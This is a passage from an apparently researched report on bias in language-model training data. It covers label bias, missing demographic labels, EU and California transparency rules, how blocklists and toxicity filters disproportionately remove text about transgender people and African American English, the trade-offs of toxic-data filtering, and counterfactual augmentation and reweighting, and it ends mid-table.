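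The result on shortages contradicts the usual advice to add more examples of neglected groups. It agrees with Rolf and colleagues' results on the census records, which both studies used, though it seems to contradict their finding that the mixture of groups was the most consistent influence on performance. In the census records, the number of women barely matters in Rolf and colleagues' fitted curve, and Ceccon and colleagues could remove 80% of the women without effect. Presumably education and working hours predict income similarly enough for men and women that a model can learn most of what it needs from men, whereas it can learn very little about horses from photographs of cars.

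The absolute number of examples also matters. A fifth of the women in the census data is still about 2,000 people. Rolf and colleagues saw the sharpest losses when a group almost disappeared from the training set. So the usual advice is sound for a group that has few examples and differs from others in how the features relate to the answer. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest that a team with a small number of carefully labelled examples from a disadvantaged group should save them for testing the model, where they would probably help more than in training.

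One weakness of these experiments is that the test data were random samples of the original records, which the researchers treated as the truth. They measured only the bias they had added, so if arrest records already overstated reoffending among Black defendants, the experiments would not have shown it.

They also tried to detect label bias without any outside information, by comparing how well a model separates positive from negative cases within and between groups. In nearly every dataset, their measure rose as they flipped more labels. But flipping some of a group's labels makes its outcomes harder to predict. The health software's costs were easy to predict for both races, so such a measure might well have missed the problem. Another record of the outcome, like the hospital's diagnoses, is much stronger evidence.

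### From classifiers to language models

These experiments used models that predict a single outcome, such as income or disease, so their results apply only partly to language models. The finding on labels probably applies best to post-training, where people's ratings of a model's answers act as labels. If raters mark down answers written in a regional dialect, more ratings from the same people will only teach the model their preference more thoroughly. In pretraining, the label is the next word, so a corpus in which nurses are nearly always "she" contains something like label bias.

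Proxies are much harder to remove from prose than from a table, as the PNAS study of CVs illustrated. The model will nearly always be able to tell the groups apart, so it is more important to get the labels right.

The reassuring result on shortages is probably the one that applies least well to language models. Languages and dialects differ in vocabulary and grammar, which makes them more like the animals and vehicles than like the men and women in the census. A model can learn some general things from English, but it can't learn the words of a language it has never seen. Measuring this is also difficult because a learning curve requires dozens of training runs, and nobody can afford to pretrain a large model that many times. A team can instead draw the curve for fine-tuning, or for much smaller models, and hope that the large model behaves similarly.

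### Text that carries no demographic labels

Every check that compares groups requires knowing which examples belong to which group, and web text rarely includes that information. In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) wanted to test whether language technology works less well for people of lower social class. They knew of no suitable collection labelled with speakers' class, and gathering such details about real people would have raised privacy problems. They instead labelled 95,000 lines of dialogue from 19 films and television series by class, race and region. Because they couldn't reliably tell which character was speaking, they gave each production one set of labels for all its characters.

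They then measured how well several language models from 2023 predicted the dialogue. They used the usual measure, perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss and is higher when a model predicts the text less well. For American series about white characters, average perplexity was 275 for the lower class, 229 for the middle class, 206 for a mixture of middle and upper, and 302 for the upper class. The first three figures fit the idea that models are best at handling the speech of better-off people, but the upper-class figure does not. It was the second highest of all the white groups, and it came from a single comedy, *Arrested Development*. With only one or two series in most categories, Cercas Curry and colleagues could not clearly separate the effect of class from the style of particular scriptwriters. Their results for speech recognition were more consistent, with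 fewer errors for white and higher-class characters.

Another approach is to use a classifier to infer each author's group from the writing. This relies on stereotypes and is inaccurate for small groups. Suppose that 1% of authors belong to a group and a classifier is right 95% of the time, both for members and for everyone else. It will correctly flag 0.95% of all authors and wrongly flag another 4.95%. The team would estimate that the group makes up 5.9% of authors, nearly six times the true share, and about five in six of the flagged authors would not belong to it. The team can correct the total if it knows the classifier's error rates, but it needs some authors whose group it already knows to measure them.

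Checking a random sample by hand is slower but often good enough. If 2% of 1,000 randomly chosen documents are in a certain dialect, the true share is probably within 0.9 percentage points of 2%. But if a dialect makes up one document in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will most likely contain none, and reviewers would have to read about a million documents to find a hundred in that dialect.

Word counts like those Görge and colleagues made for the Small Heap don't need such labels, so auditing a large corpus this way takes the least work. However, the counts cover only text about a group.

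### What documentation shows and hides

Good documentation could make some of this investigation unnecessary. If a datasheet had listed the health software's label as "total medical spending in the following year", any reader could have objected that spending is not the same as illness. Datasheets can also record whose outcomes are missing, if the person filling them in has noticed. They are less useful for proxies, which someone has to find by calculation. Most documentation formats call for descriptions rather than measurements, so Ceccon and colleagues propose adding a "data bias profile", a short set of numbers for shortage, label bias and proxies. They give no thresholds for how much bias is too much, so for now the profile is mainly useful for comparing datasets.

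The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official six-page template, which covers the model and its provider, the sources of the data, and how the provider handled copyright limits and illegal content. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce rights such as copyright and data protection, and fairness gets much less attention.

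In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues looked for these summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They graded the five documents they did find against 242 criteria. The best was for Apertus, a family of Swiss models, and received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 received a D and an F, though Microsoft had not labelled it as a summary under the Act. The makers of Bielik, a Polish model, used an optional comments box to mention that their data included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, a detail that would help someone looking for gaps.

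That search came before anyone could be penalised. The EU's AI Office now enforces the requirement, while the AI Act's rules for certain high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

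A similar law in California has required a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories since January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, considers the early results broad and vague. OpenAI, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr points out that nobody can use such statements to work out how a dataset might affect particular groups. He doubts that more detail about the contents would be enough, because it would still not explain why a company chose those data or how anyone could challenge the choice.

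Orr's best example is web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, and outsiders don't know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Orr cites research showing that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A company could truthfully list "publicly available web pages" as a source even if its crawler had missed every blog written by an older adult.

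## Removing harmful text with filters

After a crawler has collected its pages, the developer discards many of them. Some are spam or broken text, and others contain abuse or pornography that the developer doesn't want a model to learn from. There are billions of pages, too many for people to read, so developers filter them with software, and its mistakes affect which groups remain in the training data. If a team finds too little text about a group, its own filter may have caused part of the shortage.

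### How filters choose what to delete

The simplest filter is a blocklist, which deletes every document that contains any word on a list, whatever the context. The makers of C4, a widely used corpus of English web pages from 2019, used one called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces it to an effort to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Blocklists are easy to run and anyone can inspect them, but many words have innocent uses. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested the C4 list and Hatebase, a list of slurs, on a sample of the web. One of the C4 list's five most frequent matches was "dick", which is also a man's name, and Hatebase most often matched phrases that included "married to".

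A toxicity classifier is a model trained on comments that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. The best known, Perspective, estimates how likely a text is to be toxic on a scale from 0 to 1. The score doesn't measure severity, so a text that scores 0.7 may be milder than one that scores 0.5. The developer sets a threshold and deletes every text that scores above it. Perspective's documentation suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose.

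Another approach is to delete a fixed share of the pages. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus scored web pages in nine languages for toxicity and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each, according to *Apertus* (2025). This makes the amount of deleted text predictable, but if only 1% of the pages in a language were toxic, at least four fifths of the pages deleted in that language would be harmless.

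Quality classifiers learn to distinguish chosen reference texts from ordinary web pages, and the developer keeps the pages that most resemble the reference. OpenAI's reference for GPT-3 was Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and Meta's for its LLaMA models was pages cited by Wikipedia. These filters are meant to remove junk rather than abuse, but they also discard more of the text by people who don't write like an encyclopedia or a novelist.

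Filters can disagree about the same harmless sentence. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) gives the example of a sentence from a web page explaining that doctors scrape rough skin off a wart to reveal tiny blood clots. It contains no word from the C4 list or from Hatebase, so both let it through. The toxicity classifier used for Dolma, an open training corpus, flagged it, perhaps because skin and blood often come up in violent comments. A page of advice on safe sex could easily pass the classifier but be blocked by the C4 list, which includes "sex".

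### An audit of seven systems

Stranisci and colleagues studied whose text such systems remove. They took English pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and picked out sentences that mention someone's gender or region of origin. They found these sentences by matching words for nationalities and gender identities and looking up named people in Wikidata, a public database.

The study tested four filters, which were the C4 list, Hatebase, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it. The table covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, and gives the percentage of them that each system flagged.

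| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Central America | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 | 46.4 |
| Hatebase blocklist | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 15.1 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 29.0 |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 | 6.5 |
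| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 | 37.9 |

The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged a larger share of the sentences mentioning transgender people, although companies and researchers on different continents had built them. The blocklist could therefore limit what a model learns about transgender people, and a guardrail could then block some of what it did learn. The other three filters did not show this pattern, so the paper's conclusion that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups is too broad.

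These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they do not mean that the blocklist would delete three quarters of everything written about transgender people. Suppose, hypothetically, that the four filters together flag 10% of all sentences about cisgender people and 6% of all sentences about transgender people. The C4 blocklist would then flag 4.85% of all sentences about cisgender people and 4.6% of those about transgender people, which is slightly fewer. The blocklist accounts for a larger share of the flagged sentences about transgender people, but a full comparison would need the unflagged sentences too.

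The figures for Central America are so extreme that they may come from a batch of similar pages. The whole regional analysis used fewer than 10,000 sentences, and the two systems aimed at hateful language, Hatebase and HateBERT, flagged almost none of the Central American sentences. Sexual advertisements that name a nationality would produce this result, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

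To compare the systems with human judgement, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. They considered the possible harm of keeping each one and of removing it, then decided whether to remove it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those a guardrail had flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it gave practical information, as the passage on warts did. The next most common was that it expressed a political opinion that a model should be able to represent.

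The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because both wanted to keep most sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. Some of their verdicts are also hard to reconcile. They marked an advertisement for webcam performers for removal because it treated sex workers as goods, but kept an advertisement for "call girls" in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented.

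The 88.5% also cannot be taken as an error rate for the whole web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to be harder cases than usual. All the text was in English, and two students at one university cannot represent the groups concerned. Even with generous allowance for these limitations, it is unlikely that most of the flagged sentences deserved deletion.

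The filters also missed a good deal of harmful text. Of the sentences that no filter flagged, MD-Judge classified 2,948 as toxic or harmful in how they represented people. About a third of the problems Llama Guard reported in unflagged sentences concerned privacy and another third intellectual property, which none of the filters was designed to detect.

### How much text is at stake

The earlier benchmark by Stranisci and Hardmeier gives a better idea of the scale, because they counted everything a filter removed from a sample. They first read 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the developers' methods for removing harmful text into eight types. These included blocklists, bans on certain websites, the use of only trusted sources, and an unspecified "safety policy". The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no such method.

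They then ran seven filters over five samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries, or from minorities with roots there, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. Toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of mentions of every group, though usually a larger share for women than for men.

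These differences barely change the balance of the corpus. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before the blocklist and 21.2% after it. A quality classifier that favoured pages resembling those linked from Reddit had about ten times the effect, in the opposite direction. It removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women, so women's share rose to 24.7%. A team worried about gender balance should probably examine its quality filter first.

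Some of the mentions of women that the blocklist removed may also not be a loss. Among Western women, the occupation that harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor. A developer may have good reasons to leave out pornography, but it should then look for other text about women. Otherwise, sex will still account for too much of what it deletes about them.

Quality filters do not reliably remove harmful text, because well-edited prose can be vicious and many novels contain sex and swearing. The classifier based on pages linked from Reddit kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters flagged as harmful.

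The benchmark counts only people with an entry in a public database, so it cannot detect the loss of an anonymous forum post or a page in a minority dialect. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a small study of queer slang, suggests that quality filters affect such text too. A model trained on Dolma was worse at predicting slang sentences that a quality classifier rated poorly, but its performance was not significantly related to toxicity scores. This is only a correlation, and informal sentences may be harder to predict for other reasons.

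### The discoveries of 2021

Dodge and colleagues had already found most of these problems in 2021, when they rebuilt C4 with and without its blocklist. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the text. The deleted documents averaged some 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. A long document has more chances to include a blocked word, so a blocklist is more likely to remove books, court judgments and detailed medical pages.

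The researchers grouped 100,000 of the deleted documents by subject and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The filter was more likely to delete documents that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. In small samples of deleted pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, including discussions of same-sex marriage.

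They also used a model trained on tweets to sort the documents by dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. This is the most serious evidence against blocklists, though programs make many mistakes when looking for very rare dialects, and web pages are not much like tweets. The blocklist was also not the main reason African American English was scarce in C4. It made up 0.07% of the documents after the blocklist was applied, which means it was only about 0.11% before.

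Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested several methods for reducing toxic output on a trained model, GPT-2, instead of filtering a corpus. They measured the model's perplexity on harmless tweets. With one method, perplexity doubled for White-aligned English but rose more than fourfold for tweets that mentioned minorities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English, and this ratio rose to almost 400 when the researchers applied one method at full strength.

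They blamed the labels in the data used to train the methods to detect toxicity, which is another case of label bias. Annotators who do not know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in a large share of the toxic examples, and a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

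*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested filters directly on pretraining data. The team trained models with 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above a chosen Perspective threshold. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. In sets of 25 texts generated without a prompt, the model trained on unfiltered data produced at least one toxic text 16% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on the most heavily filtered data.

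The most heavily filtered model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The damage was worse for text about women than for text about men, and worse for African American English than for White-aligned English. Filtering also made Perspective's scores a less reliable measure of the results. Human readers considered most of the high-scoring output from the strongly detoxified models harmless. Of the high-scoring texts from the most heavily filtered model, 30% contained the word "gay".

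These comparisons rely on the models' loss. Welbl and colleagues point out that a large gap in loss is evidence of bias, but a small gap is not evidence of fairness. They prove this for a filter on a model's output. If the filter lets through at least a fraction ε of whatever the model writes on any subject, the loss on a document of *n* tokens rises by at most

−(ln ε)/*n* per token.

Suppose a filter rejects nine out of ten texts about actresses. For a document of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 2.3/100, or 0.023, which is hardly noticeable beside a typical loss of 2.4. Yet users would see the model avoid the subject almost completely. A team needs to read what its model writes about each group as well as measure how accurately it predicts text about that group.

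### What filters cost the model

Removing toxic text also removes text a model could have learned from. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. The table covers some of the models trained on a version of C4 that included the pages its original blocklist had removed. The last three columns give the percentage change from a model trained on the whole corpus. A decrease is good for toxic output but bad for the other two measures.

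| What the researchers removed | Text left | Toxic output | Recognising toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.9 | 95% | −9 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity score above 0.7 | 86% | −24 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 76% | −35 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | −52 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Pages with a word on the blocklist | 79% | −26 | −1.8 | not given |
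| The least toxic pages | 92% | +16 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Moderate filtering seems worthwhile here. A threshold of 0.5 cut toxic output by about a third and made the model only 2% worse at answering questions. The blocklist removed almost as much text and did the same harm to the model's ability to recognise toxicity, but it cut toxic output by only a quarter. At the strictest threshold, the loss in recognition nearly tripled. Some of the fall in question answering may come from training on less text.

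Recognizing toxic text matters because moderators use language models to find abuse. The best models for that task were trained without the least toxic pages, so a company building a moderation tool should remove those pages, while one building a children's tutor should remove the most toxic ones. Longpre and colleagues also found that quality filters improved most question answering but increased toxic output. This fits the later finding that such filters let harmful text through.

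Their averages don't show who bears the cost, but the results of Welbl and colleagues suggest that it is uneven.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

If a model that has seen abuse is better at recognising it, the same knowledge might help developers suppress it later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, make this argument. They start from the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to lie close together. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept *i* as

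max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all other concepts *j*,

where each *v* is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them.

A model trained on very little abusive text might have a direction for toxicity that almost coincides with its direction for religion. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then also make it worse at discussing religion. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the number of examples of it increased.

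They then trained models of one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained each version twice. Afterwards they tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it writes. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. The table compares the models trained with 0% and 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is Perspective's average rating, from 0 to 100, of a model's replies to prompts that mention various demographic groups.

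| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

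The 4chan posts made the model more toxic without any correction, but less toxic with every correction. Strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model's general ability, so comparing versions with a similar loss is fairer. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a toxicity of 8.2 and a loss of 2.85, both lower than the clean model's 19.8 and 2.88 with strong steering. The benefit of steering shrank when the share of 4chan posts went above 10%, and the researchers say developers should find the right share for their own models by experiment.

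The experiment is a good argument against assuming that the cleanest data will produce the safest model, but it is a weaker guide to fairness. The models were small, and the researchers judged them with Perspective, which has known errors on dialects and minority groups. They also did not test whether the 4chan posts changed how well the models handled any group's language. Most importantly, 4chan posts abuse minorities and do not fill the shortage of text by them. Restoring the medical pages and African American English that a blocklist deleted is a different policy and carries less risk.

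### Why removing knowledge lasts longer than removing an attitude

Developers who keep toxic text in the training data depend on a later correction, which users may be able to undo. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can switch off its steering or train it further. Filtering seems safer for some kinds of content, since the model never learns what was removed. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), filtering appears to give lasting protection, even against further training, when it removes whole fields of science or engineering, but it does not when the aim is to prevent a tendency such as toxicity.

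The likely reason is how much information it takes to restore what is missing. Someone who wants virology help from a model trained without any virology has to supply thousands of facts. A model trained without insults still learns the words "stupid" and "go away", what anger is and which groups exist from other text, so it needs only a few examples to combine them. The evidence on filtering knowledge is mixed, however. Casper and colleagues cite an ineffective attempt to filter the training data of an OpenAI open-weight model, and results for narrow scientific topics were also poor.

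Stereotypes are probably closer to attitudes than to fields of knowledge. A model can learn to associate nurses with women from millions of polite sentences that no toxicity filter would remove, so deleting the openly sexist ones will not remove the association. A dialect is a body of knowledge, with its own vocabulary, grammar and idioms. If a filter removes most of the text in a dialect, the model will be hard to repair without a lot of new text. A little further training may therefore undo the filter's benefit without repairing the damage.

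### Checking what a filter removed

A team can check for this damage only if it keeps the deleted text, or at least a random sample, and records which word or score caused each deletion. Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting what a corpus excludes as well as what it contains, and published C4 with and without blocklist filtering so that others could compare the two versions.

The most useful figure is the removal rate for each group, which is the share of its documents that the filter deleted. The team should calculate this from all the text, not only from text that some filter has flagged. It should also compare the shares that survived, because one group's removal rate can be much higher than another's without changing the corpus much. C4's blocklist removed documents in African American English at almost seven times the rate for White-aligned English, and the surviving shares were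 58% and 94%, so the dialect lost more than a third of its relative presence. The same blocklist removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men, but the surviving shares were 95.8% and 97.7%, so mentions of women fell by only about 2% relative to mentions of men.

To test how a filter treats different dialects, the team can run it on text whose dialect is known. *How AI Fails* (2025) describes two sets of 10,000 tweets for this purpose, one in African American English and one in standard American English. Pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in each dialect, are better because any difference in their scores must come from the wording rather than the subject.

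People then need to read some of the deletions. A random sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share that were mistakes to within about five percentage points. The team should draw a separate sample for each group it cares about. Readers should include members of those groups and should consider, as Stranisci and colleagues asked their students to, what harm would come from removing each document as well as from keeping it. They should also read a sample of the text the filter kept to see what it misses.

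Finally, the team can train small models with and without the filter. Developers often choose their data with small experiments like this, according to *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026). It helps to train a third model after deleting the same amount of text at random. If the third model is as bad at a dialect as the filtered one, the cause is the smaller quantity of text, but if it is better, the cause is which text the filter removed.

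Many of the mistakes will be easy to fix. If a few words on a blocklist account for most of the wrongly deleted pages, the team can remove those words and run the filter again. This costs far less than paying people to write new text to replace those pages.

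## Rewriting and rebalancing existing text

After a team restores pages that its filter wrongly deleted, the corpus may still mention a group too rarely or show it in only one role. The remedy that takes the least work is to reuse the existing text. The team can edit sentences to describe someone from another group, or leave the sentences unchanged and adjust how often the model trains on them.

### Swapping words

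Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of sentences in which words for one group replace words for another. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, set out an early version for gender. With later refinements, the procedure has five steps:

1. Make a dictionary of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". Görge and colleagues asked a language model for candidates, discarded those that never occurred in their corpus and had a person check the most frequent of the rest, which left 142 pairs.
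2. Find every sentence that contains one of the words.
3. Replace each of these words with its partner, unless it refers to someone the text names. Otherwise Queen Elizabeth would become a king.
4. Repair the grammar. "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so the program has to work out its part of speech. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example "her teacher was proud of her", which should become "his teacher was proud of him".
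5. Add the new sentence to the corpus beside the original, or put it in the original's place.

*FairLangProc* (2025) describes a software package for this kind of work. It distinguishes two-sided augmentation, which keeps both the original and the rewritten sentence, from one-sided augmentation, which keeps only the rewritten one. Suppose nine in ten nurses in a corpus are "she" and nine in ten engineers are "he". Two-sided augmentation gives every "she" sentence a "he" copy and vice versa, so both professions end up half female.

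One-sided augmentation usually replaces mentions of the more common group with mentions of the rarer one. If a program changes half of all male mentions to female ones, women rise from 10% to 55% of the engineers, but also from 90% to 95% of the nurses. This removes the stereotype about engineers but strengthens the one about nurses. Developers still use this method because keeping both the original and the changed sentences can double the amount of text. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) points out that this slows training.

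Lu and colleagues tried two-sided augmentation on a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. They measured how differently it linked an occupation to "he" and to "she" in otherwise identical sentences. Augmentation cut this difference by 66%, and the program's accuracy rose from 67.2 to 67.4 on a 100-point scale. The test favored augmentation, though, because the test sentences differed by the same kind of swap as the training sentences.

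Some swaps are harmless, such as replacing "she" with "he" in "She is a talented engineer who designs bridges". In other sentences, the meaning depends on the group mentioned, and *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* gives "he has hot flashes because of menopause" as the result of a careless swap.

Swapping words can do more damage in news. One report in the Small Heap, Görge and colleagues' sample of web pages, news and Wikipedia, was about a teacher whose supporters said a Catholic school fired her after she listed her female partner's name in her mother's obituary. A program changed "catholic" to "hindu", producing a grammatical sentence that blames a Hindu school for something people said a Catholic one had done.

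Gender swaps can also produce falsehoods that are harder to spot. Another sentence in the Small Heap mentions a billionaire investor who said he had enough support to put on the ballot a plan to split California into six states. The program changed "he" to "she", but the investor was Tim Draper, a man. The sentence didn't name him, so a rule that protects named people would not have prevented the error.

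### Repeating real documents

A developer who doesn't want to invent text can resample the corpus by repeating documents about an underrepresented group or dropping some about an overrepresented one. Reweighting has a similar effect without changing the corpus. It multiplies each document's contribution to the loss by a weight, so a document with a weight of 3 counts about as much as three copies. Both methods also work for text *by* a group, if the developer knows who wrote it, whereas swapping words can only change whom a text is about.

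The drawback is that repeating or dropping text adds no new text on rare subjects. The Small Heap has 16,725 mentions of Christianity and 377 of Buddhism. To even these out by repetition, a developer would have to repeat each mention of Buddhism about 44 times, and the model might well memorize particular pages. To even out all five religions by dropping text, the developer would have to cut each to 377 mentions, which would discard 93% of the total.

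Repeating documents about women also doesn't change the roles in which they appear, since most of the extra nurses would be "she" as well. To break the link between gender and job, the developer has to weight sentences by both together. In the nurse example, a weight of 9 on each sentence about a male nurse would bring the model's best estimate to an even split. But the model would then depend heavily on a few sentences. If there were only ten and three came from a sitcom about an incompetent male nurse, the sitcom would have a lot of influence.

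### How many swaps are any good

Görge and colleagues tested two one-sided programs on the Small Heap. The simple one swapped the words in each eligible sentence with a probability of one half. The context-aware one skipped any sentence that contained a year or a word such as "president", "war" or "died", because edits to sentences about politics and history often make them false. It also estimated how many sentences it needed to change to reach a balance. A language model usually chose the replacement word and then checked whether the new sentence was grammatical and factually correct.

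One person then judged 100 sentences from each program for each attribute. In the table, the percentage of sentences changed is out of those that mention the attribute. The last column gives the Demographic Representation score, which is 0 when the groups are equally common.

| Attribute | Program | Sentences changed | Correct decisions | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Simple | 190,000 (38%) | 40% | 0.216 → 0.121 |
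| Gender | Context-aware | 80,000 (16%) | 77% | 0.216 → 0.080 |
| Age | Simple | 18,000 (34%) | 23% | 0.355 → 0.054 |
| Age | Context-aware | 1,300 (2%) | 78% | 0.355 → 0.334 |
| Religion | Simple | 6,100 (30%) | 6% | 0.409 → 0.217 |
| Religion | Context-aware | 1,200 (6%) | 46% | 0.409 → 0.378 |

The simple program brought the age groups close to balance, but more than three quarters of its decisions were wrong, such as changing "our children" to "our midlevels". The context-aware program made far fewer mistakes but barely changed the balance for age or religion. Its correctness scores are also less impressive than they look, because the judge gave credit for rightly leaving a sentence alone. Since the program changes only 2% of sentences, most of its 78% score can come from sentences it left unchanged.

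Some of the remaining errors probably come from the instructions. The prompt for choosing a replacement word recommends turning a Buddhist monk into a "Jewish monk", although Judaism has no living monastic tradition. The language model that checks the facts is given only the original and edited sentences, so it can flag a pregnant man but can't verify which school fired a teacher.

The simple program's gender score of 0.121 doesn't show which group is ahead, but the program almost certainly turned a male majority into a female one. An even split required changing 178,391 male mentions to female, and the program edited 189,667 sentences, each of which must have contained at least one male word. If it did overshoot, its score means that about 62% of the gendered words were now female. The context-aware program probably changed too few mentions and left about 58% of the gendered words male.

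### Does the wording of pretraining text cause bias?

Editing pronouns is worthwhile only if the edits change what a model learns. Comparing models trained on different corpora can't isolate the effect of pronouns, because any two corpora differ in many other ways. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test with Pythia, a family of models with public training data in a known order and saved copies from many points in training. They went back to a saved copy and repeated the rest of pretraining on the same text in the same order, but with every masculine pronoun replaced by a feminine one.

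They did this for four models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, over the last 21 billion tokens, or 7% of training. For one model, they also did it over the last 21%. They then tested the models on sentences from WinoBias, which measures how models link pronouns to occupations, by asking whether "him" or "her" could replace a phrase such as "the librarian". All the retrained models picked the stereotyped pronoun less often, and the largest came to favour the opposite of the stereotype. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to more and less stereotyped versions of a sentence. The models remained about as good at predicting the last word of a passage, an unrelated task.

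This shows that the pronouns matter, but it doesn't show that the models learned anything about particular jobs. If half the occupations in such a test are stereotypically female, a model that always answers "her" gets a perfectly unbiased score. Some of the improvement could have come from a general preference for "her".

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, used a more precise intervention on OLMo 2, another family of open models. They found the WinoBias sentences on which a model showed bias, then changed pronouns only in training documents that mentioned the occupations in those sentences. One experiment changed male pronouns to female ones in documents about male-dominated jobs, and another changed female pronouns to male ones in documents about female-dominated jobs.

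| Model | Pronouns changed | Training steps repeated | Documents changed | Tokens changed | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Male to female | 500 | 12.1% | 0.6% | 82 |
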